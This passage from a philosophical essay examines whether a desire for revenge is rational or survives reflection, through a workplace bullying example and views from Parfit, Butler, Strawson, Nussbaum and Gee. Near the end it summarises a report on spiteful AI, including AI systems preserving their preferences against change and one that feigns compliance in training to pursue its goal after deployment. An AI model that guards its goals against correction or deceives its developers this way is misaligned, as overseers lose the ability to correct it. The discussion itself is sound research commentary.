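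Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), the robber has seen the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but this makes the robber no more likely to leave. If actions were rational whenever they came from a useful disposition, these would be rational too, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He argues that a useful policy requires only the disposition, and that the harmful actions are unwelcome side effects.

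Unlike the drugged man, who frustrates his own aims, a vengeful person who retaliates gets something she wants. In a later paper, MacIntosh argues that when making a threat would serve a person's aims, it can be rational for her to change those aims first, so that carrying out the threat serves the new ones. Someone who did this would become vengeful on purpose. When she later retaliated, she would be doing what she then wanted, but her original reason for acquiring the desire would not show that the suffering she caused was worth wanting.

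Full information would make some of these changes harder. Parfit points out that a person can hardly keep a belief if she remembers acquiring it only because it would benefit her, so she would need a hypnotist to make her forget. A fully informed Leah has forgotten nothing, so she couldn't talk herself into believing that bullies deserve to suffer merely because the belief would keep them away. Desires are easier to keep. Someone who learned to like olives to please her in-laws can remember why she did it and still enjoy them.

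### Vengefulness or a policy of deterrence?

Kavka points out that someone who intends to retaliate as a deterrent may have no desire to do it, and may strongly want not to. The usefulness of deterrence is therefore a reason to be disposed to retaliate, and being vengeful is only one way to have that disposition. Kavka notes that a person could instead hand the decision to someone eager to punish, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. If Leah could protect herself in one of these ways, she would have no strategic reason to want anyone to suffer.

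A person committed to deterrence and a vengeful person may both retaliate after an open threat has failed. They behave differently in other situations, at least if they have no further motives.

| Situation | She wants only to deter | She wants the wrongdoer to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could foresee the punishment or will ever learn of it | Does nothing | Punishes |
| Everyone would believe a faked punishment | Fakes it | Punishes for real |
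| Everyone blames a man she knows to be innocent | May punish him | Leaves him alone |
| Bad luck has already ruined the offender | Punishes if others need a warning | May be satisfied |

The vengeful person does better in the third row. She wants the wrongdoer to suffer, so it matters to her who that is. Deterrence depends on what other people believe, so someone who cared only about deterrence would have no objection to punishing a scapegoat.

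The Center on Long-Term Risk faces a practical version of the problem in its work on AI. It wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour to deter it, but not out of a desire to harm the offender. Since the punishment may look the same either way, the organisation calls for tests that could distinguish the two motives, possibly by examining an AI's reasoning about why it punished.

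A strategic reason to be vengeful also lasts only as long as the strategy works. In another of Parfit's examples, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then, just as a rescue party lands, his former master forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he is given a coconut. If the former slave ignores this threat too, both will die. Parfit concludes that the former slave should now try to lose this disposition, even though it freed him.

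The same would be true of Leah if she moved to an office where management reliably dealt with bullies. If she had kept her vengefulness only for protection, she should be glad to lose it. Her wish that Mateo suffer might be terminal, but her wish to keep that wish would be instrumental. Railton's test depends on what she would want herself to want, so it would count her vengefulness only while it was useful.

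### Resentment in a calm person

Leah could also think her desire is justified whether or not it is useful. In sermons published in 1726, the English clergyman Joseph Butler distinguished sudden anger from settled resentment. Sudden anger can follow any hurt, including an accidental one, and Butler thought its purpose was self-defence. Settled resentment responds to a wrong, so people can feel it long afterwards and on behalf of strangers. If a colleague knocks coffee over Leah's notes, her anger should pass when she sees that he tripped. Her resentment of Mateo rests on her judgement that he wronged her, and calming down gives her no reason to change that judgement.

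Butler thought this resentment was useful because it motivates people to uphold justice, as Gee (2014) notes in *Retributive Hatred as a Reactive Moral Attitude*. But Butler also held that people owe goodwill even to those who injure them, and that resentment becomes malice or revenge once it destroys that goodwill. So he defended calm resentment and condemned the desire to make someone miserable for its own sake.

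In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson treated resentment as part of taking other people seriously. He contrasted it with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage or treat, as we might see a man suffering from delusions. He doubted that anyone could take this attitude towards everybody all the time and still have ordinary human relationships. If Leah stopped resenting Mateo because she came to see him as a faulty machine, she might feel calmer, but she would no longer be treating him as a responsible adult.

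It is less clear that taking Mateo seriously involves wanting him to suffer. *The Retributive Emotions* (Holroyd, 2010) quotes Strawson, who connects resentment with a "readiness to acquiesce in the infliction of suffering on the offender". Holroyd treats this readiness as a desire for suffering, but acquiescing in something is weaker than wanting it. A colleague of Leah's could accept that Mateo will lose his funding without hoping for it. Holroyd also discusses the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who thinks that people who resent a wrongdoer respect him as someone who has to answer for what he did, while people who seek vengeance respond to disrespect with more disrespect.

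Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be fitting even when it makes things worse for the angry person. If a friend betrays you, the betrayal is a reason to be angry even if you would be better off staying calm. But a reason to be angry isn't by itself a reason to want your friend to suffer, since you may only want her to recognise what she did.

Cherry (2023), in *Feeling Revengeful*, argues that anger and revenge can each occur without the other. Anger moves people to confront its target, but revenge is only one way to do that. People can also feel revengeful without being angry, for example if they enjoy planning revenge or want closure. If Cherry is right, showing that Leah's anger is fitting would not show that her wish for revenge is fitting, and calming her down might leave the wish in place. Cherry defends some revengeful feelings in oppressed communities,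 under what she calls the success model, and denies that successful revenge has to mean putting others down. But someone who gets even only by flourishing isn't vengeful unless she also wants her enemies to suffer.

### Defending the wish for suffering

Butler, Strawson, Srinivasan and Cherry therefore give Leah's desire for revenge less support than it might seem. Michael Moore argues that wrongdoers ought to suffer, but a person could make this judgement about desert without hostility, as Moore did when he imagined himself as the criminal. If Leah accepted his view, she could vote against Mateo for retributive reasons without any personal interest in hurting him.

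Jeffrie Murphy comes closer to defending her. He writes, "I want Jones to be hurt", about a man who has injured him and is now unrepentant and doing well. He argues that such hatred can protect a victim's self-respect, although there may be good reasons not to act on it. Holroyd objects, much as Hampton's critics do, that a victim could defend her self-respect without wanting anyone hurt, for example by wanting the offender to admit what he did.

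Holroyd proposes that people may impose suffering as a means to some further purpose only when no feasible alternative would achieve that purpose with less suffering. If a formal complaint would do as much for Leah's self-respect as wrecking the project, she should make the complaint. Holroyd still thinks that a desire for the wrongdoer's suffering can be justified if we understand it narrowly enough. The principle also does not apply to retributivists who think that deserved suffering is good in itself, because they have no further purpose that milder means could serve.

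Gee defends a desire of this kind, which he calls retributive hatred. He argues that a wrongdoer owes his victim guilt, shame and an apology as well as compensation, and in serious cases should accept some hardship for her sake. If the wrongdoer refuses, Gee thinks the victim can still demand that he bear a burden, and may hope that someone imposes it on him. Gee defends an attitude towards certain wrongdoers, and explicitly does not defend feuds or vigilantes.

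His argument fits Leah's case only in part. Mateo has never apologised, so he still owes her something. But much of the value of guilt and penance seems to come from the wrongdoer accepting them. Mateo will not connect the lost funding with the bullying, so he can't accept it as a penance, and it is doubtful that the loss could reduce what he owes her.

Barton (1996), in *Revenge and Victim Justice*, goes further than Gee and defends revenge as a form of justice. He defines it as personal retribution, argues that it is often rational, and proposes that courts give victims a controlled way to take it. A court could check the facts and limit the penalty, which would remove some of the usual objections. The court would also make the punishment public, so his proposal offers little support for a secret vote.

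### Nussbaum's dilemma

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger normally includes a wish for payback, and that this wish goes wrong in one of two ways. The victim may wrongly suppose that the offender's suffering undoes the harm, or can, in a phrase that Cherry quotes, "atone for or annul the damage". If Mateo's project fails, Leah still doesn't get back the years when she dreaded going to work. Or the victim may see the offence as a loss of status. Hurting the offender can then succeed, because it lowers him relative to her, but Nussbaum thinks it is a moral mistake to care so much about relative status. She argues that a reasonable person who sees these problems will turn from payback to making the future better.

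Only the first of these is a mistake that information could correct. Leah might understand that Mateo's failure will repair nothing and still want to rank above him. Nussbaum disapproves of that wish, as Harsanyi disapproved of malice, but her disapproval isn't evidence that reflection would remove it.

A retributivist can say that he makes neither mistake. He wants the offender to suffer because the offender deserves it, and he may fully accept that the suffering repairs nothing. He also need not be seeking status, since a judge who sentences a stranger has none at stake. Gee separates retributive hatred from malice and spite, which he describes as competitive because they are ways of raising oneself by bringing someone else low. To test which Leah feels, we could offer her a promotion that puts her far above Mateo but leaves his project alone. That should satisfy her if she cares only about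 status, but it won't if she thinks he deserves to lose something.

Someone who agrees with Nussbaum could reply that desert is a more respectable version of the idea that harm can be undone. Murphy, for instance, wants to restore "the proper moral balance". If he means that harming the wrongdoer cancels the original harm, he is making the mistake Nussbaum describes. A retributivist can avoid that mistake by saying that nothing is cancelled or restored, and that desert needs no further justification. This escapes Nussbaum's dilemma, but it doesn't show that the retributivist is right about desert, because he still has to answer Mackie and Greene.

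A bare wish to see the offender suffer avoids the dilemma even more easily, because it involves no belief that could be mistaken. If Nussbaum called the wish pointless, Leah could agree and still have it.

These arguments are about what a reflective person could consistently want. None of the philosophers tested how victims respond to them, so we cannot infer from the arguments how many people would still want revenge after reflection.

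### Would a vengeful person protect the desire?

A person who wants something for its own sake usually has a reason to go on wanting it, because wanting it makes her more likely to bring it about. Suppose Leah expects a course of therapy to make her forgive Mateo before the vote. If she wants him to suffer, she has a reason to put off the therapy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk relies on this idea in its report on spiteful AI. It expects an AI's preferences to be "stickier" than other aspects of its behaviour, because agents will generally work to preserve them. If so, it might be worth preventing spite early in training even if developers fail to give the AI the goals they intended. An AI with the wrong goals but no spite would be less likely to start destructive conflicts or to cause suffering for its own sake. The report's suggestions include selecting AI systems by their own scores, regardless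 of whether they beat their rivals, and filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite.

One of its examples shows how training could produce extreme vengefulness without anyone noticing. Suppose several AI systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. If no system betrays another during training, none of them carries out the punishment, so training never penalises its severity. Later, when betrayals do happen, the systems might punish them far too harshly. A system might also protect its goals deliberately. In another scenario, an AI settles on a goal, works out that it is in training, and behaves as its developers want so that it can pursue the goal once it is deployed.

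The report gives a reason to expect preferences to be sticky, but no measurements. Even if the reason is sound, it supports protecting a desire only while having it makes a difference. Suppose Leah values the failure of Mateo's project at 10. If she stays vengeful, she will certainly vote to end its funding. If she doesn't, there is an even chance that she will take pity on him. Keeping the desire until the vote is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her. If the harm from lost sleep and neglected friends amounts to 3, she does better to keep it. The day after the vote, the desire can no longer help make the project fail, but she still loses sleep over it. She then has reason to let it go, even judged by what she wanted all along. A more general desire that wrongdoers should suffer could keep making a difference, because there will always be more wrongdoers.

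The calculation also leaves out any wishes Leah has about her own character. Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, wanted to kill Steve but also wished to be a better man, free of hatred, so he had reasons both to keep his hatred and to get rid of it. People who are tired of an old grudge have a similar conflict, and some work hard to lose the grudge. An AI would resist losing its spite more consistently if it approved of that spite or had no wishes about what to want. Its success would depend on how much control it had over its training. People have little direct control over their desires, and can swear never to forgive someone but find a few years later that they no longer care.

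A desire that someone has protected from change has not necessarily survived reflection. Leah would have reason to welcome some facts, such as who sent the worst of the messages, because she wants the right man to suffer. But if she is afraid of pitying Mateo, she also has reason to avoid finding out how his own manager treats him or picturing his face when he reads the letter. So if vengeful people do protect the desire, we should expect them to avoid the kind of reflection Brandt had in mind. Such avoidance may be one more reason some grudges last for decades.
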